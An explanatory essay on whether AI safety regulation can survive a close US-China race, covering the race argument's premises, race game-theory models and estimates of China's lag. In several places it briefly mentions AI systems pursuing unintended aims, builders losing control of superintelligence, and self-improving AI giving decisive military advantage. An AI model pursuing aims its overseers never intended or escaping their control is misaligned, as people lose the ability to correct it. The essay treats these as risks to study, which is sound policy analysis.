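# Can safety regulation of transformative AI survive a tight race between great powers?

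## What does the argument say, and who makes it?

Transformative AI is artificial intelligence that could change the economy, science and military power on the scale of an industrial revolution. A few companies in the United States and China build the most capable current systems, called frontier models. Some of these companies hope to build superintelligence, which is AI much more capable than humans at nearly all mental work. Such systems could do great harm if terrorists or criminals obtained them, or if the systems pursued aims their makers never intended. Governments could require tests and safeguards before release, roughly as they do for medicines and aircraft, or slow development until safety research catches up.

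Many politicians, officials and developers argue that safety regulation is too risky for a country in a close AI race, because complying with rules takes time that a rival would use to overtake it. In the American debate, the rival is China. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* dates the worry to 2017, when China's State Council published a plan to become a world leader in AI by 2030. The worry has since become US government policy, and the introduction to the White House's *America's AI Action Plan* describes the country as "in a race to achieve global dominance" in AI.

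### The four premises

The argument rests on four premises, and it fails if any one of them is false.

1. Safety measures slow the side that adopts them. The speed or capability that a developer gives up by testing, securing and aligning its systems is the *safety cost*. (To align a system is to make it reliably pursue the aims its developers intend.)
2. In a close race a small delay can decide the outcome.
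3. The rival will not slow down too.
4. No agreement could make the rival slow down reliably.

A *lead* is the time a follower would need to reach the leader's present capability. Suppose the leader is L months ahead and spends d months on safety while the follower keeps its pace. The lead shrinks to L − d, so the follower moves ahead if d is larger than L. Spending six months on safety would reduce a 24-month lead to 18 months, but would put a leader who was two months ahead four months behind. A *tight race* is one in which the lead is short enough that each side believes a modest delay could keep it from finishing first.

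The subtraction rests on some unstated assumptions. It treats all safety measures alike, although a duty to publish a safety plan and a six-month halt in training would give very different values of d. It also assumes that the follower's speed doesn't depend on the leader's. If the follower advances partly by copying, a pause by the leader slows the follower too.

Even if all four premises are true, they show only that regulation could keep a country from finishing first. To conclude that the country should not regulate, one must also judge that losing the race would be worse than the accidents and misuse that haste makes more likely. Most people who use the argument do not state that judgement.

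### Three versions

People often confuse three claims of different strength. The strict version is that regulation is impossible under rivalry, whatever anyone would prefer, because competition will eliminate every rule that slows development. A single such rule that survived the rivalry would refute this claim.

The conditional version holds that a country can take time to make AI safe only if it has a comfortable lead. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the American developer Anthropic, made this argument in February 2025 to ChinaTalk, a publication on China and technology. Discussing American bills to measure and perhaps restrict the dangers of AI, he agreed with the objection that China would jump ahead if the United States slowed itself down, calling it "absolutely correct". But he suggested that with a two-year lead, the United States might spend six months making its systems safe and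 still be ahead. If the two countries were level, each would have to fear both domination by the other and whatever unsafe system the other built.

Amodei therefore asked how to get the lead. A country can develop AI faster, but that leaves less time for care. It can also slow its rival, and for this he favoured export controls on advanced chips, while granting that the plan "may be futile". He was doubtful about agreement with Beijing because, while one law can bind every American company at once, the two states live in a "Hobbesian international anarchy", with no authority above them. He thought treaties might make things 10% safer, which he considered worth having. In his view, only compelling evidence that AI threatened every country could achieve more, and he told people who want a pause to make producing such evidence their first task.

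Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, had published a longer and more alarming account the year before, in *The Free World Must Prevail* (2024), part of his essay series *Situational Awareness*. It contains all four premises. He thought safety might require delaying six months at a critical moment, or diverting a large share of compute (the computing power, mostly from specialised chips, used to train and run AI models) to alignment research. He expected the delay to matter because of recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research to build more capable successors. Progress could then become so fast that a few months would separate roughly human-level systems from far superhuman ones.

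He used the 1991 Gulf War to illustrate the military consequences. A coalition with a technological lead of 20 to 30 years destroyed the world's fourth-largest army in a 100-hour ground war and lost 292 troops. He argued that a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could be as decisive. He expected China to compete at full strength by building more power capacity than the United States and stealing the key algorithms.

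Aschenbrenner wrote that an international safety treaty "seems fanciful" because of how much a country could gain by cheating. After the arms control of the 1980s, the United States and the Soviet Union each still had thousands of nuclear weapons, so neither could have left the other defenceless by secretly building more. If a few months of secret work on AI could bring lasting superiority, each side would have an enormous incentive to cheat, and to do it first for fear that the other was about to. He would offer China a deal once it was clear that the United States would win. Until then, he thought, safety depends on the American lead, because the United States can "cash in" parts of it to work on safety. A two-year lead would leave room for that, but a two-month lead would leave "no margin at all for safety".

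Amodei and Aschenbrenner disagree about how fear would affect governments. Amodei hoped that proof of a grave danger might persuade rivals to restrain themselves. Aschenbrenner had already argued that a government alarmed enough to want a treaty will also understand what the winner of the race gains, which makes the treaty both desirable and fragile. Both were guessing about a situation that had not yet arisen. In a tight race, though, their positions are much the same as the strict version, because there is no comfortable lead to give up. People can therefore cite the conditional version for or against regulation, depending on how large they think the American lead is.

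The political version is more modest than either of the others. Politicians cite the race as a reason to oppose particular rules, without any theory of when safety would be feasible. At the AI Action Summit in Paris in February 2025, Vice President J. D. Vance said that he had come to talk about AI opportunity, not AI safety, and warned that "excessive regulation of the AI sector could kill a transformative industry" (Roll Call, *JD Vance Addresses the AI Action Summit in Paris*, 2025). In the same speech he said, "The AI future is not going to be won by hand-wringing about safety" (The Washington Times, 2025). Elsewhere he feared that if Americans paused for safety, they might end up "enslaved to P.R.C.-mediated A.I.", as the law professors Yonathan Arbel and Matthew Tokson quote him in *The AI Race Isn't Real* (2026).

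Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War, stated the value judgement that others leave out. In the January 2026 AI strategy of the Department of War (2026), formerly the Department of Defense, he told his staff to accept that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". He did not estimate either risk. He counted obstacles in testing, evaluation and certification among the "blockers" to eliminate. He also ordered the creation of a board that meets monthly and can waive non-statutory requirements, and he wanted the latest commercial models in use within 30 days of their public release. The strategy concerns military AI and the department's own procedures, so it is not a direct argument against regulating private developers.

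The political version of the argument is older than the present alarm about superintelligence. In 2018 Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's head, told the Senate that restricting innovation in areas such as facial recognition would make the United States fall behind Chinese competitors, according to Transformer. The investor Marc Andreessen later called Chinese dominance the "single greatest risk of AI" in an essay against safety regulation. Arbel and Tokson collect further cases from Congress and lobbyists, who cited the race to argue for a ten-year moratorium on US state AI laws.

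Companies have an interest in making this argument. "Attach the word China to anything and you can get it done," Samm Sacks of the think tank New America told Transformer. That is a reason to check the premises carefully, but it does not make any of them false. In 2026, that interest also became a less reliable guide to who makes the argument. When Amodei called for pacing, which means deliberately slowing frontier capabilities so that safety work can keep up, the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind and Elon Musk backed him, according to Mint's *America versus China*. President Trump called the proposal a "sick conspiracy". He argued that the country must not lose its lead, because "whoever wins AI wins", as Kumari (2026) reports in *AI slow down*.

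### Is there a race at all?

Trump's phrase makes sense only if there is something to win. A race ordinarily has a finish line, a lasting prize for whoever finishes first, and rivals heading for the same place. Critics have disputed whether each of these applies to AI.

In *Most Technologies Aren't Races*, published on Astral Codex Ten in 2023, the blogger Scott Alexander challenged the idea that the AI race has a finish line. He pointed out that nobody won the electricity race. Edison got rich, but the balance of power did not change, and every developed country now has electricity. The same was true of cars and computers. Nuclear weapons were different because a country either had them or did not, and there was no slightly worse version. Alexander thought AI was more like the stealth bomber, because a country two years behind has somewhat worse AI and can catch up.

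He allowed one exception, a "fast takeoff" in which a system improves itself so quickly that a rival six months behind could not catch up. But he argued that nobody would then have time to correct the system between one level and the next, and the winner would almost certainly lose control of it. People who invoke the race thus face a dilemma, because a delay does little harm if AI is a normal technology, and alignment matters more than speed if coming first would be decisive.

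The argument is good against anyone who dismisses the dangers of AI and also insists on winning. It is weaker against Aschenbrenner, who described a middle case in which the acceleration lasts months or a few years. That is fast enough for a lead to matter, but slow enough for the leader to use part of it for safety. Much of the dispute over the race depends on whether this middle case is likely.

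Arbel and Tokson mainly dispute the claim that winning the race would bring a lasting advantage. They argue that knowledge about AI leaks through published papers, poached staff, theft, and distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of a stronger one. OpenAI released o1, its first reasoning model, in September 2024 and kept its methods quiet. Four months later the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model of the same type. Competitors had learned where to put their effort just from seeing that o1 worked. On this view, the leader's progress also speeds up the follower, and a country could win for good only by permanently disabling its rival, through conquest or the threat of annihilation.

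Arbel and Tokson concede that some leads last. Leaders in stealth aircraft and in the lithography machines that make advanced chips have stayed ahead for decades because those fields depend on industrial capacity and on know-how that is hard to write down. Frontier AI depends on both chips and ideas, so it falls somewhere between these fields and those where leads don't last.

Alvin Wang Graylin, a technology fellow at the Asia Society who worked in China for much of the past two decades, denies that the United States and China want the same thing from AI. In a 2026 Council on Foreign Relations podcast episode, *The Myth of the AI Race, With Alvin Wang Graylin*, he said that only one or two Chinese laboratories share the American fixation on reaching human-level AI first, and that Beijing's priority is to get good-enough AI into about 70% of industry within four or five years. His best evidence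 is that China turned down Nvidia's H200 chips to protect its own chipmakers when Washington offered to sell them, although he put their performance at roughly twice that of Huawei's. A country racing to the frontier would have bought the chips, though one preparing for a long contest might also refuse them to avoid depending on a supplier that could cut it off.

Graylin also rejects the claim that China will not slow down if the United States does. He said that China already regulates AI more heavily than Europe, and that its internet regulator has checked more than 700 models before release. But he added that these rules have not slowed Chinese developers much. That is evidence that a country can regulate AI without losing much time, which counts against the first premise. We can infer little from it about whether Beijing would accept a rule that did slow China down, and some of the checks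 he described concern propaganda.

The usual reply to all these critics is that superintelligence would be the exception. Aschenbrenner expected it to overcome even a nuclear deterrent, by finding hidden submarines and multiplying missile defences. Graylin doubts that any system could gain so much so quickly, because new knowledge requires experiments, which take time. Arbel and Tokson note that many Chinese nuclear systems are not networked, and they expect self-improvement to run into diminishing returns and hardware shortages. Still, they grant that the strategic advantages of superintelligence are "potentially enormous". They answer that nobody should build it before learning to control it, so they are now arguing against running the race rather than denying that one exists. Mark Beall, a former Pentagon official who favours hard competition with China, reached a similar conclusion. Beall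 (2025) told Congress that the superintelligence race "cannot be won – only survived", and that a narrow deal with Beijing might be possible if each side could verify it.

The critics are persuasive about AI as an ordinary industry but much less so about rapid self-improvement, where the second premise is strongest. Governments may also race even without good reason. Arbel and Tokson warn that each side's investment looks like aggression to the other and provokes more investment, so believing there is a race can cause one.

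### What would test each premise

Formal models of technology races bear on the first two premises, because they predict when competitors will trade safety for speed and whether a closer race makes them do it more. Both premises can be expressed in months by comparing estimates of the American lead with the time that testing and reporting take. The conditional version assumes that a leader will use some of its lead for safety, which can be tested against how countries and companies have behaved when they were ahead. Whether the strict version holds depends on which safety laws legislatures have passed or dropped during the race, and China's laws are evidence on whether it would ever slow down.

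The claim that no agreement could hold takes the most evidence to settle. Soviet and American limits on nuclear weapons are evidence against it, and the many failures of arms control are evidence for it. For AI, the answer depends on whether each side could detect cheating and on what would make both governments sign an agreement and keep it. Dealings between Washington and Beijing since 2023 are relevant both to this claim and to the third premise, that China will not slow down.

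## What do models of technology races predict about safety?

Game theory is the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose. To model a race, a theorist writes down what each side can do, what it gains by winning, and what it loses if the rival wins or the technology causes a disaster. The theorist then looks for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no side could do better by changing only its own. These models are useful for working out what a government would have to believe for cutting safety to be its best move. They are no guide to how dangerous AI is, because most of the numbers in them are invented.

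### How a lead buys safety

Much of the later work builds on or disputes *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), a short paper from Oxford that models several teams racing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c and picks a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). Its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI then works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

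A team that wins without a disaster gets 1, and a disaster leaves everyone with 0. A team that loses to a safe winner gets 1 − e, where e is *enmity*. It ranges from 0, where a team doesn't care who wins, to 1, where a team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose two teams know each other's capabilities and the leader is ahead by Δ. Once the leader has picked its safety level s, the follower has two options:

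- It can let the leader win. This is worth s(1 − e), the chance that the leader's AI works multiplied by the value of losing safely.
- It can undercut the leader. To get the higher score it must choose a safety level just below s − Δ, so this is worth almost s − Δ.

The leader's rival gains by undercutting if s − Δ is greater than s(1 − e), which simplifies to s > Δ/e. The leader wants as much safety as it can have without losing, so it chooses s = Δ/e, or total safety if Δ/e is 1 or more. Armstrong and his co-authors give the same formula.

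| Lead (Δ) | Enmity (e) | Leader's safety (s) | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 80% |
| 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 20% |
| 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 50% |

A wider lead and lower enmity both increase safety. The lead is measured in disaster risk, not months. A lead of 0.1 means that the follower could catch up by accepting a disaster risk ten percentage points higher than the leader's. In an exact tie, the formula gives no safety, however low the enmity, which is close to the strict claim that rivalry eliminates every safety rule.

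The teams in this model have no government above them, but we can use its payoffs to work out what would happen if a law bound only the leader. Suppose the leader is ahead by 0.1, enmity is 0.5 and the law requires total safety. The follower can now win with a safety level just under 0.9, and has no reason to go lower. The leader loses the race but has a 90% chance of living beside a rival's safe AI, which is worth 0.9 × (1 − 0.5) = 0.45, compared with 0.2 from racing. At an enmity of 0.9, the leader does better by racing, which is worth 0.11, than by losing safely, which is worth 0.09.

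Armstrong and colleagues did not make this calculation, which assumes the follower uses all its slack for safety. If so, the leader loses first place under the law but may still be better off, unless it thinks losing is nearly as bad as catastrophe.

The paper also covers larger numbers of teams and different amounts of information. It draws each team's capability at random from a range between 0 and an upper limit μ. A high μ means that skill matters more than risk-taking. With maximum enmity and μ = 2, its formulas give these chances of disaster:

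| What each team knows | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability, not even its own | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own capability | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% | 67% |

More teams generally mean more danger, except when capability matters a lot and each team knows only its own. In that case, only weak teams take big risks, and a weak team is less likely to win against many others.

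The paper found, surprisingly, that information can reduce safety. Teams that know nothing about capabilities all choose the same moderate level of precaution, whereas a leader that can see a rival close behind cuts safety sharply. The paper suggests that teams should merge where possible, and that secrecy about capabilities might sometimes help, although it would also make trust harder to build.

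### When the follower gambles

The follower in that model never deploys anything and affects the result only because the leader fears it might. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) gives the follower a real chance to act.

In their model, two states gain knowledge of a technology in three steps, each reached by chance. In each period a state can wait or deploy. The most powerful version it can build gives it the best chance of winning, but also the highest risk of a disaster that harms both states. At the second step, a state can instead deploy a weaker version that it understands better. At the third step, the technology is safe. A disaster lowers each state's payoff by 1, and losing lowers a state's payoff by e, which is always less than 1, so both would rather lose than suffer a disaster.

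If hostility between the states is moderate, or the laggard's cruder technology has little chance of working, the laggard waits instead of deploying early. The danger then rises if it catches up, because two equal states will each deploy the technology before it is safe.

If hostility is high and the crude version is fairly effective, the laggard gambles at once, because it expects to lose if it waits and recklessness at least gives it a chance. Catching up would make it more careful, because it could get the same performance from a system it understood better. In this case, a close race is safer than one with a clear leader. For a range of cases, the result provably depends on the product of e and the probability that the crude version proves decisive, whether the outcome is good or bad. A close race is more dangerous than one with a clear leader when this product is low, and safer when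 it is high.

The leader may respond by deploying a risky system early itself, to end the race before the laggard causes a disaster.

This complicates the conditional version of the race argument, in which a large lead lets the leader take more care over safety. A wider lead always helps in the Oxford model, but in this one it helps if the laggard has no hope of catching up or does not fear losing very much. If a hostile rival is desperate not to lose and still able to compete, a lead can be worse than no lead at all. Which of these descriptions fits China depends partly on the measured gap between the two countries' models.

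Stafford and colleagues also found that safer technology can make a race more dangerous. In one of their examples, with enmity at 0.3, while one state leads, both states hold back their most powerful versions if deploying them carries a disaster risk above about 20%. If the risk is below about 17%, both always deploy the strongest version they have. Cutting the risk from 21% to 16% could therefore raise the overall chance of disaster. Further safety improvements reliably lower that chance only once the states are already deploying their strongest versions at every stage. This is a reason for caution about technical fixes that make a system just safe enough to tempt people to deploy it, but not an argument against rules that restrict deployment directly.

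Higher enmity never reduced the risk in any version of the model. The effects of most other factors changed direction with the circumstances.

### What rivals know about each other

The Oxford finding that information is dangerous has not held up as a general rule. Emery, Park and Trager (2022), in *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, objected that it depends on two extreme assumptions, that the team with the higher score is certain to win however small its lead, and that only the winner can cause a disaster.

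They replaced the first with *decisiveness*, which measures how much a small lead in performance raises the chance of winning. The Oxford model is the limiting case in which decisiveness is infinite. More decisive races were usually more dangerous, because cutting corners raised the chance of winning by more.

When rivals learn each other's capabilities, they compete less if they are far apart but cut more corners on safety if they are close. The second effect is stronger only when the race is highly decisive, meaning that luck plays little part in who wins. When luck matters more, public knowledge of capabilities is often safer than each side knowing only its own. If progress in AI depends on several uncertain routes, as the modelers think it does, openness about capabilities should usually make the race safer.

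The other assumption is that only the winner's systems can cause a disaster. Without it, the danger rises with the share of overall safety that depends on the loser. Losers tend to be weaker teams that have cut more corners, and each side is tempted to rely on the other's precautions.

Emery and colleagues also argue that a state that overestimates its rival may put too much into capability and too little into safety. Their example is the Manhattan Project, in which uncertainty about German progress favoured speed over caution. They also cite Daniel Ellsberg, a former nuclear war planner, who noted that the project kept taking unnecessary risks after it was apparent that Germany would lose the war. Politicians who exaggerate how close China is could cause the same mistake by persuading developers that the race is tight when they have time to spare.

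### Prisoner's dilemma or trust dilemma?

In all these models, rivals choose their precautions separately. Reducing each rival's choice to restraint or racing helps show whether they could restrain themselves together. The table gives one country's payoffs, and the other's are the same with the roles reversed.

| | Rival restrains | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| **Restrain** | 4 | 1 |
| **Race** | 3 | 2 |

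This is a *trust dilemma*, in which each side does best by matching its rival. If the rival restrains, restraint yields 4 and racing yields 3. If the rival races, restraint yields 1 and racing yields 2. Let p be the probability that the rival restrains. Restraint then has an expected value of 4p + 1(1 − p) = 1 + 3p, and racing has an expected value of 3p + 2(1 − p) = 2 + p, so restraint is better if p is above one half.

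If the payoff for racing alone rises from 3 to 5, racing is worth 5p + 2(1 − p) = 2 + 3p. Restraint is worth 1 + 3p, so racing is better by 1 whatever the rival does. Restraint therefore fails even between countries that trust each other completely. This is the *prisoner's dilemma*, in which both sides race and get 2, although both would have preferred the 4 from mutual restraint.

The two games need different remedies. Inspections can be enough in a trust dilemma, because they raise p. In the prisoner's dilemma, confidence in the rival only makes cheating more attractive, so an agreement also needs a penalty. Here, any penalty for racing alone that is greater than 1 would turn the game back into a trust dilemma.

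*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) argues that a race to superintelligence is a trust dilemma. It starts from two assumptions held by people who want to race, that superintelligence would give the first state to build it a decisive military advantage and that governments care above all about survival. If both are true, a rival would have reason to attack the project before it succeeded. The builders might also lose control of a system stronger than any army. If they kept control, the few people in charge would have the means to overthrow their own democracy. A government that understood these risks would prefer that nobody built superintelligence, and would race only if it expected the other side to.

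The argument is strong against anyone who accepts both the military premise and the danger of losing control. It requires governments to rank mutual restraint above racing alone, and some people don't. Aschenbrenner argues against a treaty on the grounds that a few months of secret work could bring lasting superiority, which amounts to valuing racing alone at 5.

Katzke and Futerman also give an example in which a government that fears superintelligence builds it anyway. In it, the United States thinks it has a 10% chance of losing control of its own system, and a 20% chance that China will build one if the United States holds back. It considers the two outcomes equally bad, so it goes ahead. An agreement that credibly reduced the chance of China building one to below 10% would reverse the decision.

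*A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), from the American policy research organisation RAND, shows that one model can produce either game. The first country to succeed receives a payoff A and the second receives B. If either country accelerates, both lose c because of the added risk of catastrophe. If both make the same choice, each has an even chance of coming first. If only one accelerates, the careful country's chance falls to x. Accelerating against a careful rival therefore raises a country's expected payoff by (0.5 − x)(A − B), before subtracting c.

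If that gain is larger than the shared cost c, the countries are in a prisoner's dilemma. If it is smaller, mutual restraint and mutual racing are both stable. With A = 10, B = 2 and x = 0.25, the gain is 2, so a shared cost of 1 produces a prisoner's dilemma, while a shared cost of 3 makes mutual restraint stable. Even with a cost of 3, a country should restrain itself only if it is at least two-thirds confident that the other will.

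Public statements by the leading developers do not show whether they are in a prisoner's dilemma. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) reports that at the World Economic Forum in January 2026, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind was willing to advocate a pause if every competitor paused too, and that Amodei agreed. But people in a prisoner's dilemma also prefer mutual restraint to mutual racing. The test is whether each developer would still stop if it could secretly carry on while the others stopped.

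### Relaxing the assumptions

For simplicity, the early models all assume that winning a single prize ends the race, each country or team acts as a single person, a disaster hurts everyone equally, and the trade-off between speed and safety never changes. Models from 2025 and 2026 drop some of these assumptions, and their results conflict on whether fear of disaster can stop a race.

*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models a race with no finish line. Two firms earn profits continuously, and each can speed up, slow down or pause at any time. Safety research advances at a steady rate g, measured as a fraction of the firms' top speed. Disaster becomes possible when the more advanced firm gets ahead of safety research. Fudenberg and Koh focus mainly on firms, but they think their results might also apply to the United States and China.

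In this model, when the danger is low, racing is the only stable outcome of the kind studied. At intermediate levels, both racing and pacing are stable, so the outcome depends on what each firm expects the other to do. When the danger is high, pacing is stable and unconditional racing is not, even though the firms care only about their own profits.

The disaster rates at which firms race depend on how fast safety research moves. In one numerical case, firms would race at a disaster rate below 0.5 when safety research moves at half their top speed. When it moves at nine-tenths of their top speed, racing stops being stable at a disaster rate above 0.2. At a rate of 0.3, faster safety research could therefore turn an unrestrained race into one where both firms prefer to keep to the pace of safety research, because they would give up much less growth by doing so.

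Pacing in this model requires the leader to slow down and let its rival draw level. If the rival then keeps racing, the leader has wasted its lead. In one example, slowing down against such a rival leaves the leader about 1.5% worse off than racing from the start, and that small loss is enough to rule out slowing down. If safety research is very far behind, the leader races forever anyway.

Secrecy makes pacing even harder, because a firm that keeps its newest models internal for a time can cheat and build a lead before anyone notices. At intermediate levels of danger, pacing then survives only if the delay before release is short enough.

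Their *Racing to Ruin* model supports the same worry about slow detection. Firms in the model can stop developing but can never restart. If each sees immediately when the other stops, both stop by a definite point, because each knows that the other will follow. If detection is too slow, both may race until disaster is certain. When each firm thinks it sufficiently likely that the other would never stop, every equilibrium ends in disaster. Faster detection does not always help. At middling levels of trust, somewhat faster detection can tempt each firm to wait for the other to stop first, although very fast detection removes this problem.

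*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models a race in which the two countries can be unequal and a catastrophe can do more harm than winning does good. Each country either pauses or races with a 15% risk of catastrophe. If both think a catastrophe would be bad enough, both pause out of self-interest. When the two are nearly level, racing is the most likely outcome. A cautious leader may also pause while the laggard races to overtake it, which is what American opponents of a pause fear. Two of the paper's authors work at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a prohibition on superintelligence, but their model still produces a race in many cases.

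Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, reaches the opposite conclusion about fear. He models a race that has already begun, in which each side decides when to deploy by comparing the value of going first with the value of going second. A global disaster would hurt both sides equally, so it lowers the two values by the same amount and cancels out. A bigger potential disaster therefore enlarges what he calls the "suicide region", where rational players deploy although they expect to lose by it, without delaying deployment. He predicts that even a serious accident would not slow the race, contrary to Amodei's hope that proof of danger might persuade rivals to hold back.

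The risk of disaster cancels out of a country's choice between deploying and holding back only if its rival will deploy either way. If the country's restraint leads the rival to hold back too, restraint lowers the risk. Tan says that the RAND model describes countries choosing whether to start a race, while his describes countries already in one. The disagreement is therefore about the third and fourth premises, that the rival will not slow down and that no agreement could make it. A frightening enough risk can stop a race only if the governments expect to influence each other.

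Tan proposes changing the payoffs by making developers liable for unsafe deployment and having the winner share the prize. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) models a related bargain in which the leader shares other discoveries if the laggard gives up a dangerous technology.

Treating each country as a single actor leaves out the competition between developers inside it. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide limited resources between speed and safety. In the model, splitting the same total resources among more firms shifted them towards speed and raised the risk of catastrophe. Above a critical market size, firms raced even though they expected success to leave them worse off. Consolidation, regulation of resources and devices that bind firms to their promises improved outcomes in some cases. A government could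 apply such measures to its own companies, so domestic law could reduce part of the race's danger even if the foreign rival never cooperates.

These predictions assume that people calculate as the models require. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) tested this assumption with 338 participants, who played a simple race in pairs. In each round, a player chose a safe move of one step or an unsafe move of one and a half steps. Unsafe moves also brought a larger immediate payoff, but they raised the player's own risk of a setback at the end, up to 10%, 60% or 90% depending on the group.

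Players often chose the unsafe move, even in the 90% group. The researchers had predicted that a higher maximum risk would make people more careful, but they found no significant difference between the 60% and 90% groups. The best predictor of an unsafe move was that the opponent had just made one. Players who had fallen behind also took more risks, as the title says, but that result is weaker because it was statistically significant in only one of the two fullest analyses. The researchers looked for both patterns only after their main predictions had failed. The setback hit only the player who had taken the risk, so the experiment cannot show whether people would be more careful if a disaster would affect everyone.

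## How much of a lead would safety rules cost?

Several groups have estimated L, the American lead over China in months, and their estimates are mostly within a few months of each other. Estimates of d, the number of months that safety would take up, are rougher, partly because a "safety rule" can be anything from a duty to publish a document to a limit on computing power.

### How far behind is China?

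The standard estimate of America's lead over China in AI comes from Epoch AI, a research group that measures AI progress. Its Capabilities Index combines many tests of AI models into one score. For each day since 2023, Epoch calculated how long ago the best American model had scored no higher than that day's best Chinese model, treating scores within one point as equal. The gap averaged seven months and was never shorter than four. It peaked at 14 months in May 2024, when a Chinese model first surpassed GPT-4, which OpenAI had released in March 2023. These figures run to about the end of 2025.

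The gap between American and Chinese models seemed to narrow and then widen during 2026. In July, the UK's AI Security Institute found that leading Chinese models matched American ones released four to seven months earlier, compared with six to ten months for most of 2025 (NDTV, *Chinese AI Is Catching Up To The US Faster Than Before*). In September, Mozilla, which promotes open models, put the lag of the best downloadable models at 4.4 months (Tom's Hardware, *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*). By November, Epoch judged GLM 5.3, from the Chinese developer Zhipu, to be six or seven months behind Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 (Tom's Hardware, *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat*), and Anthropic had since released a better model. The three groups used different tests, which may explain some of the change.

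Release dates probably understate the American lead. According to a December 2026 analysis in ChinaTalk, Anthropic and OpenAI often use their best models internally for months before releasing them, while Chinese companies tend to rush to release theirs. Accounting for this would add about two months to the lead, by the same analysis.

All these figures also measure how long ago American models reached the performance that China has just matched, not how long China would need to match today's best American model. The blogger scaling01 warns in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* that the time China would need is harder to estimate because it depends on future chips, talent and growth rates. The two lengths of time are equal only if China makes the same progress as quickly as the Americans did.

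### Chips and copying

China's main handicap is compute. The Institute for Progress (IFP), an American think tank, estimates that the top American laboratories have about 16 times as much as the Chinese ones, even counting what Chinese companies rent abroad. According to ChinaTalk, IFP calculated from past growth in capabilities with compute that this advantage should give the American laboratories a lead of about 13 months, and estimated that distillation shortens it by about 6.5 months. The remaining 6.5 months is close to the gap that others have measured.

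Other counts of compute give smaller ratios. A Federal Reserve analysis from October 2025, which Just Security cites, put the US share of the world's high-end AI compute at 74% and China's at 14%, a ratio of about five to one. The Federal Reserve compared countries, while IFP compared the two countries' leading laboratories.

Much of China's AI computing power comes from American chips. 80,000 Hours' *China’s AI runs on American chips* estimates that the United States produces about 50 times as much AI computing power as China, and that American chips will supply two-thirds of China's computing power by the end of 2027. Chinese firms buy some of these chips legally and smuggle others, but mostly they rent them in foreign data centres. Chinese substitutes are improving but still inferior. According to Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute*, Huawei's new network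 for linking its chips carries less than half as much data as Nvidia's.

Distillation helps because American companies now use more than half their compute for reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error. A rival can avoid much of that computation by training on the resulting model's answers. In an experiment described in Hindustan Times' *China increasingly depends on copying American AI*, DeepSeek trained a small model on 800,000 examples from its most powerful one, and the small model's score on a mathematics test rose from 14.6% to 45.8%. The same article reports Anthropic's finding that five Chinese firms had collected more than 180 million messages from its models in five months. Saif Khan, of the Centre for Technology & Statecraft in Washington, estimates that China's lag could almost double without distillation, an estimate close to IFP's.

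Some specialists think this exaggerates the effect. *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (2026) accepts that outputs from frontier models are an excellent starting point for teaching a new model to reason, but says they are not the main source of Chinese progress. Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* describes the benefits as "very jagged", large for some skills but not for others. IFP had little evidence beyond DeepSeek's published experiments, so its estimate of 6.5 months is an informed guess.

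ChinaTalk prefers the word "drafting", after cyclists who save effort by riding behind the leader. A company a few months behind can also adopt methods that others have shown to work, buy training data after the price has fallen, or steal secrets. The analysis estimates that China would be 13 to 14 months behind if it could do none of this.

Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* lists three ways for a laboratory with little compute to stay close to its rivals: innovate faster, copy their methods or train on their models' outputs (distillation). Only faster innovation, however, gives it a chance of overtaking them. According to AI Under Heaven's *The Imitation Trap*, ByteDance's founder, Zhang Yiming, banned the company's AI division from distilling other firms' models, partly because he thought it would narrow the gap without ever letting ByteDance pull ahead.

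### The price of the proposed rules

In *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* (Astral Codex Ten, November 2025), Scott Alexander, who had earlier argued that most technologies are not races, estimated how much safety rules would reduce America's lead. He looked at the main American bills, which mostly required large developers to publish their safety policies, test for catastrophic abilities, report dangers and not retaliate against whistleblowers.

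He thought testing was the main expense, and priced it as follows:

- Two nonprofits that do similar tests, METR and Apollo Research, had annual budgets that he estimated at $5 million and $15 million.
- A large company pays higher salaries, so he allowed it $25 million.
- He expected OpenAI's GPT-6 to cost $25 billion to $75 billion to train, which made testing about a thousandth of the total at most.
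- People at AI laboratories told him that most of the burden would be complexity, staff and delay, and suggested a figure ten times higher, or 1% of training costs.
- He added perhaps another 1% for the next round of demands, which he expected to be outside audits and devices that verify where chips are.

Alexander assumed that the United States had ten times China's compute, so after a 2% loss it could still train a model about 9.8 times as big as China's best. He concluded that the effect was so small that even its direction was uncertain.

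Rohit Krishnan replied on his blog, Strange Loop Canon, that the 1–2% figure holds only if safety work is separate from everything else a company does, which it never is. He said evaluators need meetings, approvals and engineers' attention, and this "coordination friction" slows down the whole organisation. Alexander answered that he had already multiplied the bare cost by ten to cover this friction, so Krishnan was counting it twice. Krishnan accepted 1–2% as a reasonable insider's estimate of the extra cost, but said Alexander was wrong to treat friction as an added cost, because it limits how fast the organisation can work.

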